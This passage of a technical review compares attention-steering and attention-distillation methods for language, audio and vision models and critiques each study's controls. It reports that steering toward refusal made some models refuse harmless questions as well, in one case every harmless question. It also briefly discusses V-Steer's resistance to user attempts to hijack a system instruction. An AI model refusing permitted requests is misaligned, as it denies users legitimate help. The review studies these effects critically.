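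When the instruction was to refuse questions on certain harmful topics, raising SpotLight's target made two models refuse more of the harmful questions, but also more harmless questions that sounded similar. With PASTA, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless question. A benchmark with only harmful questions would not have revealed these mistaken refusals.

Guardieiro and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 8B. The table gives the percentage of outputs that met the goal, followed by average fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, as judged by another language model. They didn't rate fluency for the factual questions.

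| Task | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express a given emotion | 69.3 / 1.76 | 82.3 / 1.81 | 92.7 / 1.42 | 88.0 / 1.74 |
| Answer as if seeking power or wealth | 86.0 / 1.84 | 88.5 / 1.78 | 79.0 / 1.75 | 92.5 / 1.78 |
| Continue a sentence without toxic language | 64.0 / 1.32 | 58.0 / 1.33 | 58.0 / 1.10 | 62.0 / 1.36 |
| Answer factual questions | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |

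InstABoost has the most consistent results, but it isn't always the best. SpotLight was better at expressing emotions, but its text was somewhat less fluent. On toxic language, the plain instruction did 2 points better than InstABoost, although Guardieiro and colleagues write that InstABoost never harms performance. The uncertainty is about 9 points, so the gap could easily be chance. No steering method improved the factual answers, as expected, since more attention to an instruction to answer correctly gives the model no new facts.

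The same paper tested methods that add a fixed vector to the residual stream instead of changing attention. At higher strengths, these methods often made the text repetitive or incoherent. Steering by attention preserved fluency better, but when it failed, the answers typically became less relevant to the question. When the instruction was to sound sad and the question was "How do you define art?", SpotLight with a target of 0.4 made the model talk about its sadness without mentioning art. InstABoost still produced an answer about art at a multiplier of 19, close to the highest value tested.

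This comparison puts SpotLight at a disadvantage. A target of 0.4 is four times the one Venkateswaran and Contractor used, and above the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Guardieiro and colleagues searched when tuning SpotLight for the table. They also chose the settings that maximised adherence while keeping average fluency at 1 or above, with no condition on relevance. This favours strong steering, which probably explains part of SpotLight's low fluency on emotions.

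Each of the four papers tests its own method and reports that it does best overall. PASTA's results depend heavily on the setup. It raised LLaMA's average by 28 points for Zhang and colleagues, who tuned the number of heads, but the IFEval average by only 1 point for Venkateswaran and Contractor, who steered 75 heads in every model. Guardieiro and colleagues used the heads that ranked in the top 700 on all their tasks, a much looser cut-off than the original. Li and colleagues reported the best of three PASTA configurations, a comparison more favourable to PASTA. The models and tasks also differed, so PASTA's gain in one paper is a poor guide to its gain in another.

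## Checking whether moved attention changes behaviour

Researchers usually judge a steering method by the model's output. A better output doesn't prove that the extra attention on the marked text caused it, because the edit also takes attention away from other tokens. Attention can also move without changing the output. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, therefore measured the shift in attention as well as its effect.

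### A bias towards function words

Dangal and Shakya count articles, common prepositions and punctuation marks as function tokens. One hypothesis is that these tokens collect information from earlier words and relay it to later ones. If so, a model that attends to them more should use the preceding text better. Their method, Relay-Aware Attention, adds a constant δ to the score of every function token in every head and layer. This is InstABoost's rule applied to different tokens. At the highest setting, δ = 2, each function token's weight grows by a factor of 7.4 relative to non-function tokens.

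| Model | Random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | None significant, at best +0.33 points |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | None significant |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse at every δ, by up to 5.03 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +1.6 points on average at distances of 10–30 tokens, −0.3 at 40–90 |

At δ = 2, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not how much attention they receive.

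The evidence for this is weak. They checked the shift only at a distance of five tokens, and they acknowledge that less attention may have moved at 40–90 tokens. The measured shift is also surprisingly small. In a single row, a factor of 7.4 raises the function tokens' share by only 16–24% if they already hold about 80% of the attention. OPT's starting value of 0.0113 is also its average over all tokens at that distance, so the check may have included tokens other than function tokens.

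The paper also doesn't define the outcome of this experiment. It reports changes in "degradation", and its only formula for degradation measures how fast attention falls with distance. If that was the outcome, the experiment compared one attention measurement with another and didn't test the models' predictions. The harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B could easily be noise, because it comes from two seeds and was largest at δ = 0.1, which changes relative weights by only about 10%. All four models are small base models.

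Dangal and Shakya also inserted tokens into the text. In GPT-2, adding commas at clause boundaries lowered the probability of a word 80 tokens later by 0.007, while adding random content words lowered it by 0.029. They suggest that a new comma helps because the model computes a new vector there, while a bias only increases attention to existing vectors. But the content words went into random positions, so the difference may come from where the tokens were inserted.

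In their last experiment, Dangal and Shakya tested whether models whose attention falls faster with distance retrieve facts less well. At 80 tokens, average attention had fallen by 82% in OPT-1.3B, 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 92% in GPT-2. The models ranked the right name above three distractors in 84%, 58.5% and 10% of trials respectively. The gap between OPT and LLaMA is in the direction that the fall in attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya describe it as the opposite. The comparison can't settle the question because it covers only three models, which also differ in size and training.

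### Choosing heads by mass or selectivity

Relay-Aware Attention changes every head, so useful changes in some heads could cancel harmful ones in others. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) changed only 100 heads in audio language models. Six people spoke in turn in each recording, and the model had to describe what one of them talked about. Das added a constant to the scores of all tokens in the chosen speaker's segment and subtracted it from those in the other five. The share of descriptions that matched the chosen speaker rose from 6–16% to 91–99%, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

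To find these heads, Das asked about each segment in turn and recorded where the last prompt token attended. A head's mass is its attention to the segment asked about, and its selectivity is that mass divided by its attention to all six segments. A head that always gives each segment 12% has a mass of 12% and a selectivity of 17%. A head that gives 3% to the segment asked about and 0.2% to each of the others has a mass of 3% and a selectivity of 75%. Ranking by mass would put the first head higher, even though its attention to the segments doesn't change with the question.

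The table compares the top 100 heads from each ranking. A description counts as unplaceable if it matches none of the six segments.

| Model | Heads in both sets | Right speaker, by selectivity | Right speaker, by mass | Unplaceable, by selectivity | Unplaceable, by mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 98.3% | 64.7% | 1.3% | 14.3% |
| SALMONN | 37 | 90.7% | 80.7% | 8.0% | 15.3% |
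| Ultravox | 4 | 99.0% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 69.7% |

Ranking heads by mass still finds useful ones in two of the models. In Ultravox, no steering gave 8.0% right and 40.0% unplaceable, and steering the mass-ranked heads was worse. But these heads are in layer 6 on average, while the selective ones are in layer 23. Das didn't test random heads from the early layers, so the failure may come from steering early layers, whichever heads are chosen. Weighting attention by the length of the vector that each token contributes, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, raised the mass ranking's accuracy in Ultravox to only 20.3%.

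Das also ranked heads in text-only models, using a written version of the task. These were the language models from which Ultravox and SALMONN were built, and a model related to Qwen2-Audio. Steering the same head positions in the audio models gave the right speaker in 81–95% of trials. This suggests that the audio models track speakers largely with heads that already tracked passages of text.

### Where the extra attention comes from

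An obvious explanation for Das's result is that attention moves from the unwanted speakers to the chosen one. The softmax limits how much can move, because the unwanted speakers can't lose more attention than they had. Suppose a head starts with the weights in the top row.

| B | Chosen segment | Other five segments | Prompt text | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 38.0% | 50.0% |
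| 2 | 14.2% | 1.3% | 36.5% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 9.9% | 13.0% |

At B = 2, 71% of the attention the chosen segment gains comes from the other segments. At B = 5, only 13% does, because those segments have no more attention to lose. The other 87% comes from the prompt and the attention sink.

Das measured the same pattern in Ultravox. At B = 2, 82% of the gain came from the other segments. At B = 5, where steering reached almost its full effect, only 17% came from the other segments, 42% from the prompt and 41% from the sink.

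Das didn't test reducing only the sink's attention. Within a head, that would raise the weights of all six segments by the same factor, so it couldn't select a speaker by itself. But as with PASTA, part of the effect may come from activating heads that were nearly idle.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied the harm done by taking attention from tokens that a head relies on. They steered by adding a vector to the queries, which moves attention only if it changes some tokens' scores more than others'. The movement of attention that made steering work also harmed the model's other abilities. They tried to prevent this harm by removing the parts of the vector that caused the differences in scores. Removing them completely cancels the steering by definition, and even approximate removal largely eliminated it.

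Their solution preserves the balance between a head's main tokens and the rest, while letting attention move within each group. Das borrowed their measure of disruption, which defines a head's focus set as the smallest group of tokens that holds 80% of its attention before the edit. At B = 5, this set lost at least a tenth of its attention in 76% of combinations of head, recording and target, compared with 55% for random heads from the same layers.

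An earlier paper that tried to restore retrieval also reported side effects, though small ones. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that most of the chat models they tested retrieved hidden sentences less reliably than the base models. The loss appeared mainly when the prompt contained markers that label text as the user's or the assistant's. With these markers, the heads they examined attended less to the user's text. Wang, Bai and colleagues applied PASTA's rule to one head per layer to move attention back.

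| Model and task | With markers | With markers and steering | Without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, hidden sentence | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, hidden sentence | 92.1% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, DROP | 44.2% | 44.2% | – |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, DROP | 46.2% | 45.8% | – |

Steering recovered 31% of the loss in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. Performance fell by 0.4 points on DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic as well as retrieval. Wang and colleagues interpret this decline as a sign that steering harms other abilities, but such a small change is weak evidence of harm. The retrieval gains may also be overstated, because the researchers chose the steering strength on the retrieval task itself.

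### Choosing heads by their effect on the answer

Both of Das's rankings use attention to choose the heads. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, chose heads by activation patching, the method that Salazar and colleagues used to trace image information. They gave vision-language models an image and a text that supported different answers. For each head, they recorded its output when the model received only the image, inserted that output into the run with both inputs, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the one the image supported. They did the same with the text.

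A head's score is the smaller of these two effects, averaged over the examples, with negative effects counted as zero. A head therefore scores well only if it can move the answer in both directions. Pan and colleagues used only ten examples to choose 30 of the more than 1,000 heads. In those heads, they then raised the attention scores of tokens from the trusted source and lowered the scores of tokens from the other source. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

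| Heads steered | Answer matches image, steered to image | Answer matches text, steered to text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| 30 random heads | 47.5% | 44.6% |
| 30 random heads from the same layers | 54.8% | 50.6% |
| 30 lowest-scoring heads | 47.2% | 42.4% |
| All heads | 77.1% | 86.7% |
| 30 highest-scoring heads | 79.5% | 86.8% |

This is good evidence that the chosen heads can control which source the model follows. Patching alone couldn't show that they do this through attention, because a head's output also depends on the value vectors. The bias provides that evidence because it changes only the attention scores in those heads.

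Steering all heads works almost as well as steering the chosen 30, so those 30 are sufficient, but choosing them adds little accuracy on this task. The bias is also so large that it practically hides the other source from the highest-scoring head, where it reaches 30 in each direction (e³⁰ is about ten trillion). Removing the text gave 85.4% image-based answers, more than steering did. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that using a single source is a strong baseline when the user knows which one to trust. Steering would be more useful where each source holds part of the answer, a case they leave to future work.

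### Editing what a head reads

V-Steer changes the value vectors and leaves the attention weights alone, so it seems to offer a test of which matters more. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* for conflicts between a developer's system instruction and a user's instruction. For each head, they estimate how much each instruction contributes directly to the score of the first word of the model's response. If the user's instruction contributes more, V-Steer multiplies the system instruction's value vectors by 3.5 and the user instruction's by 0.25.

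On a benchmark of such conflicts, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system instruction in 7–11% of cases without steering and in 79–86% with V-Steer. PASTA's rule for changing attention weights reached 58–79%, applied either to all heads or to heads chosen by Zeng and colleagues' method. The mathematics doesn't support concluding from this that what a head reads matters more.

Let aₜ be a token's attention weight, vₜ its value vector and mₜ the factor applied to it. V-Steer's output is Σ mₜaₜvₜ. Multiplying the attention weights by the same factors and rescaling the row gives

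Σ mₜaₜvₜ / Σ mₜaₜ.

Only the divisor differs, so the two outputs point in the same direction when the starting weights and values are the same. Suppose the third token in the three-token example is the system instruction and the second is the user instruction.

| Edit | Head's output | Second number divided by first |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.311, 0.090) | 0.29 |
| Value vectors multiplied | (0.128, 0.315) | 2.47 |
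| Attention weights multiplied and rescaled | (0.123, 0.303) | 2.47 |

V-Steer scales each value vector without changing its direction, so it changes how strongly a token counts but not what information it supplies. Its advantage may come from the lack of a normalising divisor, which lets a head's output vector grow longer. It may also come from a difference in implementation. Groups of heads in these models share value vectors, so an edit intended for one head affects its whole group.

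A better test would keep the attention weights fixed and insert value vectors from a different prompt, then keep the original value vectors and insert that prompt's attention weights. Comparing the two effects would show whether the attention weights or the value vectors carried the relevant information on those prompts.

V-Steer does run faster than Zeng and colleagues' version of attention steering. It edits the stored values once, before the model starts generating text, and took 10.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 24.7 for their method and 10.3 without steering.

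### Controls for a steering claim

To claim that steering worked through attention, researchers need to show that attention moved as intended, that the change in behaviour depended on the chosen heads and tokens, and that it wasn't just a result of damaging the model.

Researchers should measure how attention is redistributed at the strength and distances used in the main experiment, and record which tokens lost attention as well as how much the marked tokens gained. In Das's experiment, the chosen segment gained attention at both B = 2 and B = 5, but the attention came mostly from the other speakers in one case and mostly from the prompt and the sink in the other.

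Comparison with random heads shows whether the choice of heads matters, but a single random set can mislead. Das drew five random sets of 29 heads from Ultravox, matched layer by layer to the heads under test, and accuracy ranged from 0.8% to 65.0% across the sets. In Qwen2-Audio, accuracy across five sets of 34 heads ranged only from 13.3% to 15.8%. Researchers should therefore test several random sets and report the spread. Large random sets also tend to include many of the chosen heads. In Zeng and colleagues' main test, steering a random half of all heads gave 58.6% compliance, while steering only the heads that V-Steer had rejected gave 5.4%, slightly below the 6.8% without steering.

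Applying a matched bias to other tokens shows whether the marked tokens matter or whether any similar disturbance would have the same effect. Relay-Aware Attention did not include this control, but could have applied an equal bias towards content words. Das's design comes close, because aiming the same heads and bias strength at different segments produced descriptions of different speakers.

Using the same constant for the control doesn't guarantee a fair comparison because, as with InstABoost, its effect depends on how much attention the tokens already receive. A bias of 2 raises a 5% share by 23 points but a 50% share by 38 points. A bias of about 1 is enough to raise the 50% share by 23 points. The control should therefore match the amount of attention moved.

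Researchers should also test ordinary tasks and inputs that need no correction, since steering can harm performance on both. Zeng and colleagues tested a version of V-Steer that boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%. Weaker suppression limited the loss to 1.9 points but reduced compliance from 82.9% to 60.6%. When the system and user instructions agreed, standard V-Steer lowered the average score by 2.0 points, but it lowered resistance to hijacking attempts by 8.6 points.

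A high score can even result from damaged output. At extreme strengths, V-Steer sometimes appeared to resist hijacking better because the model's text had become incoherent and no longer carried out the attacker's request. Zeng and colleagues also counted outputs that repeated the same phrase over and over. These were rare, but steering all heads raised their share from 0.02% to 0.29% while barely changing compliance.

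## Compressing language models by matching attention

Steering changes a model's attention only while the edit is in place. Attention distillation instead trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's attention matrices. The best-known examples compressed BERT. *TinyBERT* (Jiao, Yin and colleagues, 2019) reduced it from 109 million parameters to 14.5 million, and *MiniLM* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proposed a simpler method. Both are dated, since even small current language models are many times larger than BERT, but their ablations (experiments that leave out one part of a method) are still useful evidence about what an attention loss adds.

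### Learning from outputs and from attention

In ordinary distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. BERT learns by predicting words hidden from a text. Suppose the hidden word is "sofa", and the teacher gives "sofa" a probability of 0.6, "chair" 0.3 and "bed" 0.1. Normal training rewards the student only for the probability it gives to "sofa". In distillation, it also learns that "chair" was a reasonable guess. The student minimises

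output loss = −Σ p ln q,

where p is the teacher's probability for each word and q is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

This leaves the student free to reach the same outputs in a different way. Attention distillation therefore minimises

total loss = output loss + λ × attention loss,

where λ sets how much differences in attention count. One possible benefit of the attention loss is simply more feedback. In a task with two classes, the teacher's output for a text amounts to one number, while a single head's attention matrix for 128 tokens has 16,384.

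*Paying More Attention to Attention* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) had already used the term "attention transfer" for convolutional networks, which process images without queries or keys. Its attention maps were computed from a network's activations and showed which regions of an image the network responded to. A transformer's attention matrix instead records which positions read from which.

### TinyBERT

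Jiao and colleagues wanted to copy BERT's attention because Clark and colleagues had found grammatical relations in it. Their student has 4 layers and the teacher has 12, so layer m of the student learns from layer 3m of the teacher. Both models have 12 heads per layer, which the method pairs by number. For h heads, the attention loss is

(1/h) Σᵢ MSE(Sᵢ, Tᵢ),

where Sᵢ and Tᵢ are the attention scores of the student's and teacher's head i, and MSE is the mean squared difference between their entries.

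Jiao and colleagues found that training a student to match its teacher's attention scores before the softmax led to faster training and better results than matching the weights after it. The two aims differ because different scores can give the same weights. For example, scores of 5, 4 and 3 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, but their mean squared difference is 9. Matching scores also counts an error in the score of a token with almost no weight as heavily as the same error for the most attended token.

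The student also learned to match the teacher's output probabilities, as well as its vectors at the input and after each layer. Training had two stages. The first used Wikipedia text and left out the loss on output probabilities. The second used each task's own training data, enlarged with copies in which some words were replaced.

On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, TinyBERT averaged 77.0 and ran 9.4 times as fast as its teacher, which averaged 79.5. A model of the same shape trained without a teacher averaged 70.2. The 6.8-point gap between the two small models reflects every part of the method, including the extra training data. The ablations separate the effects of the losses. MNLI tests inference between sentences, MRPC tests whether two sentences are paraphrases, and CoLA tests whether a sentence is grammatical. The ablation averages also include a second MNLI test.

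| Loss left out | MNLI | MRPC | CoLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 85.8 | 50.8 | 75.6 |
| Attention | 79.9 | 82.3 | 41.1 | 71.0 |
| Layer vectors | 81.7 | 84.1 | 43.7 | 72.9 |
| Output probabilities | 80.5 | 84.3 | 48.2 | 73.5 |
| Attention and layer vectors | 71.7 | 70.1 | 11.2 | 56.3 |

Removing the attention loss lowered the score by 4.6 points, more than removing any other single loss. More than half of that drop came from CoLA. The drop in the last row overstates how much the two losses matter together, because removing both left the student's layers untrained in the first stage.

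The choice of teacher layers mattered about as much as the attention loss. When the student learned from the teacher's bottom four or top four layers instead of every third one, the average fell to about 71. This choice also determined which layer vectors the student copied, so the drop doesn't measure the effect on attention alone.

### MiniLM

MiniLM avoids the choice of layers by copying attention only from the teacher's last layer to the student's last layer. It compares attention weights instead of scores, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a teacher row t and a student row s,

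KL = Σⱼ tⱼ ln(tⱼ / sⱼ).

If the teacher's weights are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student's are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the three terms are 0.236, −0.081 and −0.069, which add up to about 0.085 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The sum is zero when the two rows are equal. Each term is multiplied by the teacher's weight, so errors on the tokens the teacher attends to most have the greatest influence.

MiniLM adds a second term for the value vectors because an attention loss can't detect a wrong one, such as the student's (1, 0) instead of (0.1, 0) in the first section's example. It takes the dot product of every pair of value vectors in a head, divides by √d, applies the softmax and compares the teacher's and student's resulting rows by KL divergence. Wang, Wei and colleagues call these rows the value relation. For the first token in the example, the teacher's row is (0.327, 0.348, 0.325) and the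 student's is (0.401, 0.401, 0.198), which gives a penalty of 0.045.

The value relation has one row and one column per token no matter how many dimensions the value vectors have, so the student can use vectors with fewer dimensions than the teacher's. The relation doesn't determine the vectors' directions, because applying the same rotation to all of a head's value vectors leaves it unchanged, but the student's output matrix can learn to undo such a rotation.

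Wang, Wei and colleagues trained students with different losses but the same data and settings. The table gives averages over SQuAD 2.0 (question answering), MNLI and a sentiment task.

| Student | Output probabilities only | Attention only | Attention and value relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, 22 million parameters | 79.1 | 80.6 | 81.9 |
| 4 layers, 19 million | 77.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 3 layers, 17 million | 74.4 | 76.8 | 78.1 |

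Last-layer attention was a better target than the output probabilities at every size, and the value relation added another 1.3 to 1.4 points. These students ran 5.3 to 10.1 times as fast as BERT. Copying attention and value relations layer by layer, as TinyBERT does, lowered the averages by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The experiments don't include a student trained on value relations alone, so they can't show how much the attention loss adds beyond the value relation.

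### Matching relations instead of attention

*MiniLMv2* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2020) replaced the attention matrix as the target with comparisons of queries with queries, keys with keys and values with values, computed in the same way as MiniLM's value relation. Before comparing the vectors, it joined those of all heads and cut the result into equal pieces, called relation heads, so that the teacher and student don't need the same number of attention heads. For example, BERT's joined queries have 768 entries, which make 48 pieces of 16, and a student with 384 entries gets 48 pieces of 8.

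This loss doesn't guarantee that the student attends as the teacher does. Flipping the sign of every query would leave the query relations unchanged but reverse the sign of every attention score. In the three-token example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become −2, −1 and 0, and the first and third tokens would swap their weights of 0.665 and 0.090.

The new targets still worked at least as well. A 22-million-parameter student averaged 82.2 with the three relations and 81.9 with attention weights plus the value relation. The 0.3-point difference is too small to show that the new targets are better, but it suggests that a student can benefit from the teacher's queries and keys without copying the attention matrix they produce. Leaving out any one of the three relations lowered the score by 0.8 to 1.0 points.

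Wang, Bao and colleagues also compared the average scores of models with 66 million parameters, all twice as fast as BERT, on SQuAD 2.0 and seven GLUE tasks.

| Model | Main training targets | Average | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 109 million parameters | Hidden words | 81.5 | 58.9 |
| Small BERT, no teacher | Hidden words | 79.1 | 53.5 |
| DistilBERT | Teacher's outputs | 77.6 | 51.3 |
| TinyBERT, first stage only | Attention and layer vectors | 79.1 | 42.8 |
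| MiniLM | Attention and value relation | 80.4 | 49.2 |
| MiniLMv2 | Query, key and value relations | 81.0 | 52.5 |

TinyBERT's first stage did no better on average than the small BERT trained without a teacher, and the newer methods improved on that control by only 1.3 and 1.9 points. The training recipes differed, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of distillation.

The CoLA scores also complicate the original reason for copying attention. On CoLA, the grammar task, every distilled student scored below the small model that had only learned to predict words. Wang, Bao and colleagues suggest that CoLA needs detailed linguistic knowledge that a model can learn from word prediction. But in TinyBERT's ablation, the attention loss helped CoLA more than any other task. Copying attention may give the student some grammatical knowledge without replacing what it would learn from predicting words.

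*How to Distill your BERT* (Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2023) compared distillation losses for both general pretraining and individual tasks, and attention transfer did best overall. It was also less sensitive to which teacher layers were used to initialize the student. When the student matched outputs or layer vectors instead, initializing it from lower rather than higher teacher layers improved accuracy by up to 17.8 points on one task.

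### Obstacles in current language models

An attention loss compares two matrices entry by entry, so the teacher and student must divide the text into the same tokens. BERT splits "forecasted" into "forecast" and "ed". If a student used one token for the whole word, its matrix would have one fewer row and column, and researchers would need a rule for merging the teacher's entries. BERT's students used its vocabulary, so this problem didn't arise, but models from different developers often have different vocabularies.

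*LEAF* (2025), a paper on compressing text-embedding models, notes that the losses of TinyBERT and MiniLM also require both models to have the same number of heads. Pairing heads by index is arbitrary. This matters little for an untrained student, whose heads can still take on any role, but a student that already works may have to reorganise its heads to match. The choice of layer also needs testing, since Wang, Bao and colleagues found that the best target was the last layer in the 12-layer BERT but the 21st of 24 in the larger one.

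Matching attention matrices also takes a lot of memory when texts are long. TinyBERT's first stage used texts of at most 128 tokens, for which all 48 of the student's matrices take about 1.6 megabytes at 2 bytes per entry. At 8,192 tokens, the matrices for one layer of 32 heads take 4.3 gigabytes, or 8.6 gigabytes per text for both teacher and student, and training needs further memory for gradients. FlashAttention saves memory by not storing the full matrices, so that saving is lost when the loss needs them.

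Most of the matching problems disappear when the student has the same design as the teacher, as with the vision transformers in the next section. Students without softmax attention raise different problems.

### A teacher that is given the solution

Researchers have also used attention losses to improve a model without shrinking it. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics, using the same model as teacher and student. The student attempts a problem. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the problem and a verified solution, then processes the student's attempt. In ordinary on-policy self-distillation, the student trains on text it wrote itself (hence "on-policy") and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

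Arib and colleagues added a loss on the last layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads. The tokeniser, heads and layers match automatically between teacher and student, but the inputs don't, because only the teacher can attend to the solution. The method deletes the teacher's weights on the solution and rescales the rest to sum to one. For example, if the teacher gives three shared tokens weights of 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05 and gives the solution 0.50, the target is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which is the teacher row from the KL example.

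The target can still reflect the solution, because the solution affects the teacher's queries and keys throughout the attempt. But rescaling discards how much attention the teacher gave the shared tokens. If the teacher gave them only 1% of its attention, the method would multiply those weights by 100 and treat them as a complete row.

The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the KL divergences of the teacher's and student's attention rows from their average. If the teacher row is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student row is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the average is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). The KL divergence from this average is 0.023 for the teacher and 0.021 for the student, so the loss is 0.022.

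The table gives average accuracy over four sets of competition problems, with 12 answers per problem.

| Model | Before training | Token loss only | Token and attention losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.75% | 29.04% | 34.02% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.80% | 42.36% | 50.76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.57% | 49.45% | 55.42% |

Adding the attention loss improved accuracy by 5.0 to 8.4 points over the token loss alone. The 4B model gained the most, partly because training with the token loss alone made it worse than the original model. Its gain over the original was 4.0 points. The two methods limited large token losses in different ways, but using the same limit for both left the 1.7B baseline almost unchanged, at 29.09%. Arib and colleagues chose the best of several attention loss strengths using these same test problems, which may inflate the 1.7B result a little, though even the worst strength gave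 31.82%.

The attention loss also kept the answers short. In the 4B model, answers during training grew from about 1,100 to 6,100 tokens with the token loss alone, but stayed between 1,000 and 1,600 with both losses. Training therefore took 5.3 hours instead of 8.0, although each token took longer to process in an update (0.12 milliseconds instead of 0.07). Part of the accuracy gain may come from shorter answers fitting within the length limit. When the limit in testing rose from 16,000 to 38,000 tokens, the 4B model's lead over the token-only version shrank from 8.4 to 5.8 points.

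It is less clear that the student learned from the solution which tokens to attend to. In the 4B model, the attention loss averaged only 0.0055 over the first 20 training steps, a quarter of the value in the worked example, so the teacher's and student's head-averaged attention was already very similar. Since the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, the attention loss may help mainly by keeping the student close to its starting point while the token loss moves it away.

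Training the 1.7B model on the attention loss alone raised accuracy from 28.75% to 30.97%. A loss that only prevented the model from changing would not have improved accuracy, so the attention loss seems to do more than that. But the gain is small for a test of 120 problems. A better control would train the student to match the attention of a frozen teacher that isn't given the solution. If accuracy rose as much, the solution could not be the reason for the gain.

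Arib and colleagues tested other ways of handling the solution's share of attention. Moving it to the shared prompt tokens in proportion to the teacher's attention gave 31.39%, and assigning it to those tokens at random gave 32.15%. Both did worse than deleting and rescaling. The random version did better than the proportional one, which suggests that differences of about a point may be noise.

### Smaller models for driving questions

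Attention losses are still used to compress models that combine images and text. In *Drive-KD*, Lian, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter student to answer questions about driving scenes, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher from the same InternVL3 family. They averaged each model's attention weights over its heads and penalised the squared difference between the averages, so the two models could have different numbers of heads. The average is a coarser target than the individual heads' weights, because different sets of heads can produce the same average.

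They divided the questions into perception, reasoning and planning, and chose different layers for each. For perception, the student matched the teacher's text-to-image attention in the first layer. For planning, it matched text-to-image attention in the second-to-last layer, and for reasoning, it matched all attention in a range of intermediate layers. The table compares students trained on the same driving data on each skill. Another language model graded their answers.

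| Training | Perception | Reasoning | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on driving data | 33.3 | 21.0 | 22.4 |
| Correct answers only | 40.9 | 29.1 | 45.6 |
| Answers and teacher's output probabilities | 39.6 | 28.2 | 43.4 |
| Answers and teacher's layer vectors | 41.3 | 31.7 | 45.0 |
| Answers and teacher's attention | 43.1 | 34.3 | 53.0 |

The attention loss added 2.3 points in perception, 5.3 in reasoning and 7.3 in planning compared with the same training without it. In perception and planning, ordinary training on the answers had a much larger effect than the attention loss. Matching output probabilities slightly lowered all three scores. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's uncertainty, because it spread its probabilities over more words for driving questions than for general ones.

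A final version combined three teachers, one for each skill, and averaged 44.1. It outscored the 78-billion-parameter InternVL3 model, which averaged 41.8, and used 4.1 gigabytes of memory instead of 171.6. The comparison favours the student because the large model had no training on the driving data. But students trained on the answers alone averaged 38.5, so the driving data by itself doesn't explain the result.

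Larger teachers didn't reliably improve the students. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter teachers with 38-billion-parameter ones lowered the 1-billion-parameter student's average score from 44.1 to 43.1, but raised a 2-billion-parameter student's from 45.4 to 46.3. Lian and colleagues suggest that large teachers' more complex representations may be harder for small students to learn.

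## Transferring attention between vision transformers

Developers often build an image classifier by taking a vision transformer already trained on a large collection of images (pre-training) and fine-tuning it, which means training all its parameters further on the new task. This usually gives better accuracy than training from scratch, and the common explanation is that pre-training teaches the model useful features, such as ways of representing textures or parts of objects. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, tested another explanation, that pre-training mainly teaches the model which image patches should exchange information. They gave an untrained student a pre-trained teacher's attention matrices and had it learn everything else from scratch. In most tests the two models were the same size, so each head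 in the student had a counterpart in the teacher.

### Copying and distilling attention

Attention Copy runs the teacher and the student on the same image. Each of the student's heads computes

output = A_teacher V_student,

so it reads where the teacher's head reads but learns for itself what to copy from there. The student also learns its own feed-forward layers. Because it never computes attention of its own, the teacher has to keep running after training, which makes the method more useful for experiments than for practical classifiers.

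In Attention Distillation, the student computes its own attention matrices and trains with an added attention loss, as in TinyBERT. The loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and student's attention rows, which differs from MiniLM's KL divergence only by a constant that doesn't affect training. After training, the student runs without the teacher.

The main test used ViT-L, a vision transformer with 24 layers of 16 attention heads each. The teacher was a masked autoencoder (MAE), which had learned to reconstruct hidden patches of ImageNet photographs without labels. The student then learned to classify those photographs.

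| Training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 83.0% |
| Attention Copy | 85.1% |
| Attention Distillation | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.7% |
| Attention Copy, untrained teacher | 72.7% |
| Attention Distillation, untrained teacher | 76.3% |

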